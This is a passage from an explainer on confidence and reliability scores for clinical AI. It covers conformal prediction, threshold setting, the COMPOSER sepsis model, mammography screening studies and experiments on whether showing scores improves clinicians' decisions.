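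CURA roughly halved the Brier score, but predicting the average risk for everyone would have scored better still. The paper's other calibration measure, the negative log-likelihood, supports the same conclusion. This is probably because the training gives extra weight to the rare outcome, which tends to make predicted risks too high. Some of CURA's improvement may therefore come from lowering those risks, which ordinary recalibration might also have done, but the main comparison doesn't include any recalibration method.

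AURC, which also depends on accuracy, exaggerates the improvement too. If the developers had kept the model without penalties, labelled every patient a survivor and used the predicted risk only to rank them, the AURC for death within seven days would have been about 0.002, the same as CURA's. This is a rough calculation from the c-statistic of the model without penalties, which was 0.85.

Better evidence comes from a comparison in which each method handles the same share of patients automatically and leaves the rest to doctors. In predicting death within seven days, CURA missed fewer deaths at most shares and also had a higher c-statistic (0.89). This suggests that CURA improved the link between confidence and correctness, though by less than the AURC implies. CURA also had the lowest rate of false reassurance on four of the five tasks, but that measure counts only patients with an entropy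 below 0.1 (a predicted risk below about 1.3%). CURA moves many patients out of that range, so some of the reduction in false reassurance comes from greater caution, as it did for GPT-5.5.

CURA's reliability score is a function of the predicted risk, so two patients with the same predicted risk get the same score. Wang and colleagues did not test it on models that write text or at a second hospital.

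### Exam questions and real patients

Many of these tests use exam-style questions, which differ from clinical work in ways that affect both confidence and accuracy. In a multiple-choice question, the right answer is always listed, so the model can compare the options, and its confidence is spread over four or five letters. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis gives no such list, and the model may never generate the correct diagnosis. *Just how sure are you?* acknowledges that its results come from multiple-choice questions.

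Exam writers also select the relevant facts and usually describe them accurately, whereas patients may leave out a symptom or insist on their own explanation. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated consultations with biased patients and found that diagnoses became less accurate. Using a separate reasoning model for the final diagnosis reduced the loss of accuracy, especially in weaker systems. A useful reliability score would fall in such consultations, but confidence based only on how well the patient's story fits a diagnosis could rise, because a biased account may fit the wrong diagnosis very well.

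Published exam questions may also appear in a model's training data, in which case high confidence may reflect memorized answers. The CRASH Lab keeps its RadLE cases and answers private for this reason. These cases are meant to be hard, however, so models may do better on an ordinary day's scans, where most findings are routine.

Some clinical questions concern events that have not happened yet. A RadLE case already has a radiologist's diagnosis, but GPT-5.5 was predicting whether patients would later develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, so some of its errors were probably unavoidable. Its nearly identical confidence in right and wrong predictions is therefore not directly comparable with results on diagnostic questions. The study also simplified the clinical picture, since the researchers entered selected measurements in a fixed format and left out 13 patients who died or were declared brain-dead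 before day 5.

A hospital can test a closed language model on its own patients by recording the model's stated confidence, its stated risk and the agreement between five new chats for each case, then computing the error-detection AUROC of each measure. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, collecting 100 errors would take about 400 patients and 2,000 chats. The provider may change the model in the meantime. Ay and colleagues could record only the model name shown on the ChatGPT screen, because the website did not show which version produced the answers.

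## Setting the threshold for a warning or a referral

After testing a score, a hospital must still decide how low the score has to be before the radiologist sees a flag or takes over the case. Suppose that at one threshold, a score flags 60% of the CT tool's wrong labels and 10% of its right ones. The table shows the results for two hospitals, one where the tool makes 50 errors per 1,000 scans and one where it makes 10.

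| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 30 | 6 |
| Correct labels flagged | 95 | 99 |
| All flags | 125 | 105 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 6% |
| Errors without a flag | 20 | 4 |
| Error rate among labels without a flag | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The score separates right labels from wrong ones equally well at both hospitals, but a radiologist has to open about four flagged scans to find an error at the first and 17 or 18 at the second. A larger share of flags are false alarms when the primary model is more accurate.

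For an error rate e, a score that flags a share s of the errors and a share f of the correct predictions gives

share of flags that are right = s × e / (s × e + f × (1 − e))

The same relation is simpler in odds:

odds that a flagged prediction is wrong = (s / f) × e / (1 − e)

Here s / f is 6, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by six at either hospital. The odds rise from 1:19 to 6:19 at the first hospital and from 1:99 to 6:99 at the second. For half the flags at the second hospital to be right, s / f would have to be 99, so a score that caught 60% of the errors could flag only about 0.6% of the correct labels. When a vendor reports how many of its flags were right, a buyer also needs to know the AI's error rate in that test.

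### Weighing a missed error against a needless review

Let m be the harm done when a wrong prediction carries no flag, and r the cost of a review that finds nothing wrong. If a prediction has a probability p of being wrong, leaving it unflagged costs p × m on average. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × r, provided the reviewer corrects every error. The hospital should therefore flag the prediction when

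p > r / (r + m)

If a missed bleed does 49 times as much harm as a needless review, the threshold is 1/50, so the hospital should flag every cleared scan with more than a 2% chance of containing a bleed.

If the radiologist corrects only a share q of the errors she reviews, q × m replaces m in the formula. If she corrects half of them, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to about 4%, because each flag does less good.

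The formula also requires a calibrated probability of error, which many scores, such as the trust score, don't provide. A hospital using such a score can instead compare thresholds on its own labelled cases, counting the additional errors caught and false alarms raised as the threshold is loosened. Suppose a looser threshold flags 80% of errors and 30% of correct labels. At the first hospital, it would catch 10 more errors but raise 190 more false alarms, or 19 for each additional error caught. At the second, it would catch 2 more errors but raise 198 more false alarms, or 99 for each. If both hospitals consider a missed error 50 times as bad as a needless review, the first should choose the looser threshold and the second should keep the stricter one. A threshold copied from another hospital can therefore be wrong even when both hospitals use the same score and have the same priorities.

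Many hospitals will instead start from the staff time available. If radiologists can reread 50 of every 1,000 scans, the hospital sets the threshold to flag 50. This choice still implies a judgment about how much worse a missed error is than a needless review. If one in 30 of the flagged scans closest to the threshold contains an error, the hospital is treating a missed error as at least 29 times as bad as a needless review. Once the hospital has calculated this ratio, clinicians can say whether they agree with it.

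### Separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions

In the vendor's test of the CT tool, 45 of 135 "bleeding" labels and 10 of 865 "no bleeding" labels were wrong. Suppose the score flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct labels in each group. It then flags 36 "bleeding" labels, of which 75% are wrong, and about 92 "no bleeding" labels, of which 7% are wrong. Combining the groups gives 26%, which is far from the rate in either one. When bleeding was rare, the Stanford monitor for brain bleeds also raised more false alarms on cleared scans than it caught errors.

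The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they can do. A false "bleeding" label may delay a blood thinner or lead to an unnecessary transfer, but a radiologist usually looks at scans labeled "bleeding" anyway, whereas a false "no bleeding" label may send a patient home with a bleed. Suppose the hospital considers a missed bleed 49 times as bad as a needless review, and an uncorrected false "bleeding" label only as bad as a needless review. The formula then gives a threshold of 2% for "no bleeding" labels and 50% for "bleeding" labels.

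If the tool's probabilities are well calibrated, the hospital flags "no bleeding" labels when the probability of bleeding is above 0.02, and "bleeding" labels when it is below 0.50. The tool switches from "no bleeding" to "bleeding" at 0.10, so the two ranges join into a single band from 0.02 to 0.50. The radiologist carefully reads the scans in this band, and the hospital accepts the tool's label for the rest.

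A single threshold on model confidence can fail to flag any missed bleeds. If a tool labels a scan "no bleeding" only when it estimates the probability of bleeding to be below 0.10, its confidence in that label is always above 0.90. A rule that flags every label with a confidence below 0.90 would then flag many "bleeding" labels but no missed bleeds.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction starts from an error rate that the user chooses, not from costs. Suppose a hospital wants sets of answers that miss the true one at most 10% of the time, and has 99 labelled cases that the developers did not use for training. The hospital proceeds as follows.

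1. For each of the 99 calibration cases, it computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If the tool gave a real bleed a probability of 0.09, the value is 0.91.
2. It sorts the 99 values from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the cut-off.
3. For a new patient, it computes the same value for every possible answer and keeps each answer whose value is no larger than the cut-off.

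If the 90th value is 0.70, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. For a headache with probabilities of 0.55 for migraine, 0.35 for tension headache and 0.10 for a bleed, the set would be "migraine or tension headache".

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, his value for the true answer is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all the values are sorted. In 90 of those positions it is no larger than the 90th calibration value, so with this cut-off the set contains the true answer with a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. For n calibration cases and an error rate α, the cut-off is the value in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

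An allowed error rate of 10% requires at least nine cases. With fewer, the cutoff falls beyond the end of the ranked list of scores, and the only set with a guarantee is the one that contains every possible answer. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases. A hospital that wants a separate guarantee for each group has to meet these bare minimums in every group.

The argument makes no assumption about the model, so the guarantee is the same for a poor model as for a good one. But a poor model's sets are larger and therefore less useful.

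### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over patients like those in the calibration set. It can fail if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts admitting different patients. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the hospital might have collected. For any particular set of 99, the long-run rate will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 999 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

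Banerji and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that conformal prediction gives "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". Bi and colleagues calibrated separately for each diagnosis, but even that guarantees an error rate only on average across patients with the same diagnosis. Banerji and colleagues also suggest giving serious conditions more weight, so that they stay in the set even when they are less likely. In the headache example, a separate, stricter error rate for bleeds could keep "bleed" in the set at a probability of 0.10.

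A set with one answer looks like a confident prediction, and a clinician may assume that it is right 90% of the time. Suppose the CT tool produces 1,000 sets, of which 600 contain one answer and 400 contain both "bleeding" and "no bleeding". The correct answer is missing from 100 sets, which is the expected 10%. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so all 100 misses are among the 600 single answers. Only 500 of those 600, or 83%, are right.

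With two possible answers and no empty sets, this always happens:

error rate among single answers = overall error rate / share of sets with a single answer

For 95% of the 600 single answers to be right, only 30 of 1,000 sets could miss the correct answer, which requires an error rate of 3% instead of 10%. But a lower error rate makes the sets larger, so fewer than 600 would contain a single answer. The hospital would have to try several error rates and measure the accuracy of the single answers each time, separately for "bleeding" and "no bleeding".

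An accurate model can also return empty sets. If the cut-off is 0.20, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.80, so a scan with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 gets no answer. An empty set never contains the correct answer, so it counts towards the permitted error rate and leaves the single answers more accurate. A hospital should treat an empty set as a referral.

### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" result

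COMPOSER estimates every hour whether a hospital patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It first uses conformal prediction to check whether the patient's data resemble earlier cases, and returns "indeterminate" if they don't. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) trained COMPOSER on records from one of two American university health systems and tested it on both. The records covered 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments.

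To decide whether to withhold a prediction, COMPOSER condenses the patient's current data into an embedding and compares it with two reference sets from the training data, one of septic hours and one of non-septic hours. For each set, it computes the share of reference hours that are at least as unusual as the patient's current hour. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER withholds the prediction.

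If new patients came from the same population as the reference sets, this rule would withhold at most about 5% of predictions. In intensive care, it withheld 25% to 28% of predictions for non-septic hours and 12% to 14% for septic hours. In emergency departments, it withheld 14% to 16% for non-septic hours and 7% to 10% for septic hours. One likely reason for the higher rates is that the developers had selected the reference hours by how much data was missing and how far off the model's prediction was. They chose the limits that gave the best F2 score, which counts a missed septic hour four times as heavily as a false alarm, because missing sepsis is considerably worse. They do not explain why they chose a ratio of four.

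In the median cohort, COMPOSER withheld its predictions for all septic hours in only 1.1% of septic patients. It labels a prediction "indeterminate" when the case does not resemble its reference cases. Shashikumar and colleagues do not report how often the withheld predictions would have been wrong, so the label's link to errors remains unmeasured.

The COMPOSER paper attributes a 77% to 85% reduction in false alarms, relative to baseline models, to the "indeterminate" label. At the second health system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network. But that network also lacked other parts of COMPOSER, including a layer that gives less weight to old measurements. If false alarms were spread evenly over the non-septic hours, withholding predictions for about a quarter of those hours would remove only about a quarter of the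 false alarms. Either the withheld hours would have produced far more than their share of false alarms, or much of the improvement came from other parts of the model. Running COMPOSER with the check switched off would show how much of the reduction comes from the label.

The results also show that alarms are right less often where the base rate of sepsis is lower. At the same threshold, 20.1% of emergency department alarms were right in the first health system, where 4.7% of hours were septic, compared with 13.4% in the second, where 2.7% of hours were septic.

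Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one at low risk. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by the amount of missing data and the underlying risk score. Staff might then order blood tests for one of these groups.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

UC San Diego Health introduced the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. Nurses who opened the chart of a patient whose risk was above the threshold saw an alert with the main reasons for it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 septic patients from the first five months with 5,065 from the almost two years before.

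In-hospital mortality was 9.5% after the introduction. A statistical model based on the earlier period, adjusted for the season, the patients' condition and other factors, had predicted 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference corresponds to 22 additional survivors. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

The reduction in mortality depends heavily on that prediction. Actual mortality before the introduction was 10.3%, only 0.8 percentage points higher than afterwards, and chance could easily explain the difference. An adjustment is reasonable because the five months covered the winter, when septic patients tend to do worse. But if the model overestimated the winter's deaths, the estimated benefit is too large. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and there was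 no comparison group from the same months.

Even if the benefit is real, it can be attributed only to the programme as a whole. The hospitals prepared for about six months, trained nurses, had doctors review the model's output before it went live, and adjusted the alert in response. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study, is aptly subtitled "more than just the algorithm". Boussina and colleagues do not report how many predictions COMPOSER withheld. They describe a system that alerted nurses only when a patient was at high risk, so neither an indeterminate nor a low-risk result would have produced an alert. The study therefore offers no evidence that the "indeterminate" result helped anyone.

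A later version sends uncertain cases to a language model first, instead of to a clinician. According to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, the developers identified a range of risk scores in which the share of correct alarms was low and hardly changed as the score rose. For patients in that range, the language model considers 19 possible diagnoses, including sepsis and conditions that resemble it.

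### PRAIM: thresholds at both ends

In German breast cancer screening, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of an AI system called Vara at 12 screening sites. At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the 461,818 women. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells Vara.

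Vara displays a result only at the two ends of its scale. It tags the least suspicious scans "normal". For the most suspicious, it has a "safety net". If a radiologist marks such a scan as unsuspicious, an alert shows her the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. Each end has its own model and threshold. The developers set the thresholds on earlier German data so that Vara would tag about 60% of scans as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In the study, Vara tagged 56.7% as normal, triggered the safety net for 1.5%, and displayed no result for the other 42%, though radiologists still read every scan.

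The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that chance could explain. These figures are heavily adjusted because radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some preferred it for scans already tagged normal, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without.

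The safety net gives more direct evidence of where the increase came from, because the software recorded each radiologist's decision before and after seeing the alert.

| Safety net in the AI group | Scans |
|---|---|
| Scan suspicious enough to trigger it | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had marked the scan unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her mind | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
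| Cancer found | 204 |

About 9% of the displayed alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second reader might have caught some of them. The outcomes of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected will become clearer only after two to three years of follow-up.

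Some of the benefit can therefore be credited to the alerts. Unlike the flags discussed so far, which warn that the AI may be wrong, a safety-net alert warns that the radiologist may be wrong. It shows the value of a second detector that interrupts only when its confidence is high.

The "normal" tag comes closer to a reliability score, and its silent failures are cancers in scans it tagged normal. Radiologists found 45 of these among 262,055 such scans, or about one in 5,800. This count excludes cancers that the radiologists also missed. They found 20 in 154,891 scans (1.3 per 10,000) in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) in the group without AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans without a tag or alert, so they may have overlooked a few cancers that a slower reading would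 have found. Another possible explanation is that they switched to the other viewer when they noticed something suspicious.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. The number of scans to read would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. The calculation uses the same adjusted comparison, and no screening site worked this way during the study.

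### A Dutch rule for when the AI reads alone

Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center studied a system in which AI would read some mammograms without a radiologist. The AI, a ScreenPoint Medical product according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, gave each exam a probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The researchers used records of 41,469 exams from Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). They chose the thresholds using half of the women and tested them on the other half.

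The rule referred 62% of exams to radiologists and left 38% to the AI. It would have detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for ordinary double reading. RSNA states that the AI alone would decide to recall "19% of women". That must mean 19% of the women recalled, since the rule recalls only about 2% of all women.

The AI was better at distinguishing cancers from healthy breasts when it was certain (c-statistic 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87), but it could still be wrong when it was certain. In one published example, a "certain" prediction would have sent a 52-year-old woman home. Two radiologists had disagreed about her case, and a further review led to her recall and the diagnosis of an early cancer.

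HealthDay (2025) reports that the researchers tried eight measures of uncertainty. They chose the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. This entropy depends only on how close the mean probability is to 0 or 1, so the rule resembles the pair of thresholds described for the CT tool, where cases in the middle band go to the radiologists. Most of the benefit may therefore come from averaging the probabilities and choosing two good thresholds.

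The study used existing records, so the radiologists' decisions were the same under both strategies, and the calculated reduction in workload can be credited to the referral rule. In practice, however, radiologists would see a different mix of exams, because younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. The records also cannot show whether a woman whom only the AI would have recalled had a cancer that no one found at the time. The researchers call for a prospective trial.

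### CoDoC: comparing the AI with the clinician

The cost formula above assumes that a reviewer never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues drop that assumption in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. Their system, CoDoC, learns when to accept an AI model's reading and when to leave the case to clinicians, depending on which is likely to be more accurate. CoDoC bases this decision on the AI's confidence score, as *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains.

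A hypothetical example shows how this changes the threshold. Suppose that among past scans in one range of confidence, the AI was wrong on 6% and radiologists on 2%. Referring 100 such scans would prevent four errors. In another range, the AI was wrong on 3% and radiologists on 5%. Referring 100 of those scans would add two errors and extra work, even though the cost formula might have flagged them at a 3% error rate. To use this method, a hospital needs past cases with the AI's confidence, the clinicians' own reading and the true diagnosis.

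Google DeepMind (2023), where some of the researchers worked, reports 25% fewer false positives than ordinary double reading on a large set of British mammograms, with the same rate of missed cancers and a 66% lower workload for clinicians. As in the Dutch study, the calculation used past readings, and because only the referral rule changed, the improvement can be credited to it. Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical, and the study doesn't show how radiologists would perform if they received only the referred cases.

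Such rules also depend on the AI's scores meaning the same thing in the clinic as in the old records. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. They found a distribution shift and needed to recalibrate the thresholds. A hospital can check for this by running a new system silently for a few weeks and comparing the share of cases it flags or refers with the share the vendor promised. A large difference is a reason to recalibrate before anyone acts on the flags. Even if the shares match, the hospital needs reference labels to find out whether the flagged cases are the ones with errors.

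## Whether showing the score helps clinicians

A score may predict errors well in a test and still not improve clinicians' decisions. The radiologist could overlook the score, or she could reread a flagged scan and miss the same thin bleed again. An uninformative score could even improve decisions a little by making people slow down. Whether a score improves decisions is therefore a separate question from whether it tracks accuracy. To measure its effect on decisions, researchers have to compare people who see the AI's predictions with the score and people who see the same predictions without it.

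### From a low score to a better decision

A low score prevents an error only if the clinician notices it, understands it as the developers intended, relies less on the prediction, and can then find the right answer herself. The success rates of these steps multiply. Suppose a score flags six of the ten bleeds that the CT tool missed. If the radiologist notices 90% of the flags, understands 90% of those, carefully rereads 80% of the scans whose flags she understood, and finds half of the bleeds in the scans she rereads, she will catch about two of the ten.

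*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* used eye trackers to study the first step while pharmacists checked medicines. The second step can fail because people read the same number differently. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out that a confidence of 75% counted as high in one earlier experiment and as medium in another.

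The third step depends on how much clinicians already rely on the AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who had first given a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one in only 10% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 86% of cases. A low score could do little for these dermatologists because they already ignored most of the advice. A high score might have persuaded them to accept more of the AI's right answers. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it suggested a wrong one. A useful warning would have had more opportunity to help these clinicians than the dermatologists.

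Showing clinicians a low score doesn't help when they and the AI find the same cases hard. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. Those who wrongly changed their minds on the AI's advice tended to be unsure already, and the AI's assessment was often unstable in the same cases. These doctors would have learned from a low score that the case was difficult, but they seem to have known that already.

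### Thirty pharmacists and a histogram

Before a pharmacy hands over a bottle of pills, a pharmacist checks that the contents match the prescription. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 American pharmacists to one of two versions of an AI that helps with this check. Both versions showed whether features such as the imprint, colour and shape matched. One version also showed a histogram of 50 predicted probabilities obtained with Monte Carlo dropout. Each pharmacist judged photographs of 100 bottles with the AI and 100 without it. The table shows how often they made the right decision.

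| AI's advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct bottle (right) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a misfilled bottle (right) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject a correct bottle (wrong) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept a misfilled bottle (wrong) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

When the AI was wrong, pharmacists with the histogram decided correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 81% without it. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse with the histogram (95%) than without it (97%). Because the AI was right for 82 of the 100 bottles, overall accuracy was a little lower with the histogram (93.1%) than without it (94.2%).

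Lester and colleagues describe the histogram as a safeguard against advice to accept a misfilled bottle. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the comparison is between 25 correct decisions out of 30 and 23 out of 30, a difference far too small to support that conclusion.

For the other bottles, when the AI advised rejection, pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected more of the misfilled bottles and fewer of the correctly filled ones, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. When it advised acceptance, they rejected more of both kinds, which looks like general caution. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt.

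Extra caution leads to more needless rejections for each error caught in a real pharmacy, because few bottles there are misfilled. The researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.46% to 79% so that pharmacists would meet enough errors. If the AI worked at its normal accuracy, 1.5% of bottles were misfilled, and pharmacists reacted as they did in the trial, those with the histogram would catch six or seven more misfilled bottles in every 10,000 and needlessly reject about 490 more correct ones. A pharmacy might accept that tradeoff of about 75 extra checks for each wrong drug stopped.

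Pharmacists with the histogram were also faster in all four situations, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. But they were younger, with an average age of 36 compared with 43, and with 15 people in each group, this age gap could explain some of the difference in speed.

*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* found that pharmacists' trust in the AI rose when they saw the histogram, but their overall accuracy did not. Pharmacists had asked for the probabilities when the team designed the display. Clinicians in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* also considered the model's confidence central to whether they would trust it. Vendors can truthfully report that clinicians want a score and trust the product more with one, but neither finding shows that a score improves clinicians' decisions.

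### The study of 272 people

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of communicating an AI's performance. The participants were 272 American adults, not clinicians, recruited from Prolific, an online pool of paid volunteers. Each read 40 short descriptions of real people, giving details such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI's predictions were correct for 32 of the 40 people.

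One group had no AI. The other groups saw the AI's answer alone, the answer after learning that the AI was 80% accurate overall, the answer with the AI's confidence in it, or the answer with the AI's accuracy for similar people. People counted as similar if they ended up on the same branch of a decision tree trained to predict the AI's mistakes.

The researchers chose cases in which the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were either both high or both low. Both were low for four of the AI's eight errors, which was a useful warning, but high for the other four, which made those errors silent failures. The average scores in the table are published figures. The other percentages are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the paper's regression models.

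| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice with a low score | Followed wrong advice with a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 78.0% |
| Answer only | 93% | 62% | 84% | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 94% | 70% | 88% | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence | 96% | 50% | 94% | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 97% | 48% | 91% | 81.5% |

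Participants who learned only the AI's overall accuracy did not do significantly better than those without an AI. Both groups that received information about the individual case did significantly better than those without an AI, and they were also more accurate than the AI itself, which was 80% accurate.

Most of the improvement came from participants accepting correct advice more often. On these estimates, a typical participant rejected 2.1 of the AI's eight errors when she saw the answer alone and 2.2 when she also saw the confidence score. Seeing the score led her to reject more of the errors with low scores and fewer of those with high scores, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

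A later article, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), applies what appears to be the same experiment to physicians. According to its abstract, information about similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The figures in Behzad and colleagues show the opposite. When the AI was wrong and the score was high, participants who saw its accuracy for similar people had almost twice the odds of following it as those who saw only its answer. Participants who saw its confidence had 2.8 times the odds of the answer-only group. Showing accuracy for similar people may therefore do less harm than showing confidence in these cases, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

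Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could find out how far to trust the score. A radiologist who accepts a "no bleeding" label may never hear that the patient had a bleed, so she might trust the score too much or too little for much longer.

### High scores and confident errors

The main objection to displaying scores is that a high score makes a wrong prediction more convincing. The income experiment supports this objection, and so does an experiment by Fregosi and colleagues. In the latter, 184 adults each answered 20 logic puzzles alone. After each answer, they saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading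 on seven and medium on five.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. Fregosi and colleagues measured over-reliance as the number of times people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, divided by the number of times they kept the right answer. This ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice had high confidence and 0.14 when it had low confidence. Low-confidence labels also led people to keep a wrong answer despite right advice. A similar ratio for this mistake was 5.96 with low confidence and 0.53 with high confidence.

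The paper calls the helpful labels "calibrated", but they were high for right answers and low for wrong ones, which is closer to error ranking. Nobody saw the advice without a label, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without labels. The helpful and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty.

There is less evidence from clinicians. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with the help of an AI that was 81% accurate. In most stages of the experiment, the AI showed a confidence percentage for each possible answer. When the highest percentage was below 90%, clinicians agreed with the AI less (by 0.19 points on a five-point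 scale) and took longer to decide than when they saw no percentages.

Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high percentages increased trust and led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy, but their results don't establish either effect. The increase in trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.169). Accuracy was 1.5 points lower with high percentages (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low ones (p = 0.675). If both results were correct, one standard error would be about 30 times the other. Swapping the two p-values would make the standard errors nearly equal, so the published table probably contains a mix-up. If so, the significant fall in accuracy may belong to the images with low percentages, which were probably harder. The paper also doesn't separate cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong, which is necessary to test for over-reliance.

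A larger study of physicians found the same pattern with a different sign of reliability. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again with a language model's answer and its cited sources. They also judged whether the sources supported the answer. Their accuracy on the questions rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model's answer and sources.

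| Physician's judgement of the sources | Wrong at first, then switched to the model's right answer | Right at first, then kept that answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians seem to have used citations like a reliability score, although citations are not one. They had some reason to, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them saw support for its answer, and on 66% of the rest. But they also gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a wrong one seemed well supported. The study does not prove that the citations caused this, because a physician who already found an answer plausible may have been more willing to see support for it.

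In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians used an AI to help identify genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. The researchers suggest that the probabilities displayed beside the AI's wrong predictions may have misled participants. Over-reliance also occurs without a score. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them.

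Clinicians who rarely override an AI may be accepting its errors, though their agreement is sometimes presented as a success. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode only 1.7% of predictions made with 90% to 99% confidence. If 5% of those predictions were wrong, clinicians accepted at least 66% of the errors. A vendor who cites a low override rate should also report how many of the accepted predictions were right.

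One reply to the objection is that the pharmacists did better with the histogram when the AI was wrong, although Lester and colleagues do not report whether the AI's confidence appeared high in those cases. Another is that a display can do more good than harm overall even if it makes some errors more convincing. In the dermatology study, when physicians thought the sources supported the answer, they corrected 93 wrong answers and abandoned 15 right ones.

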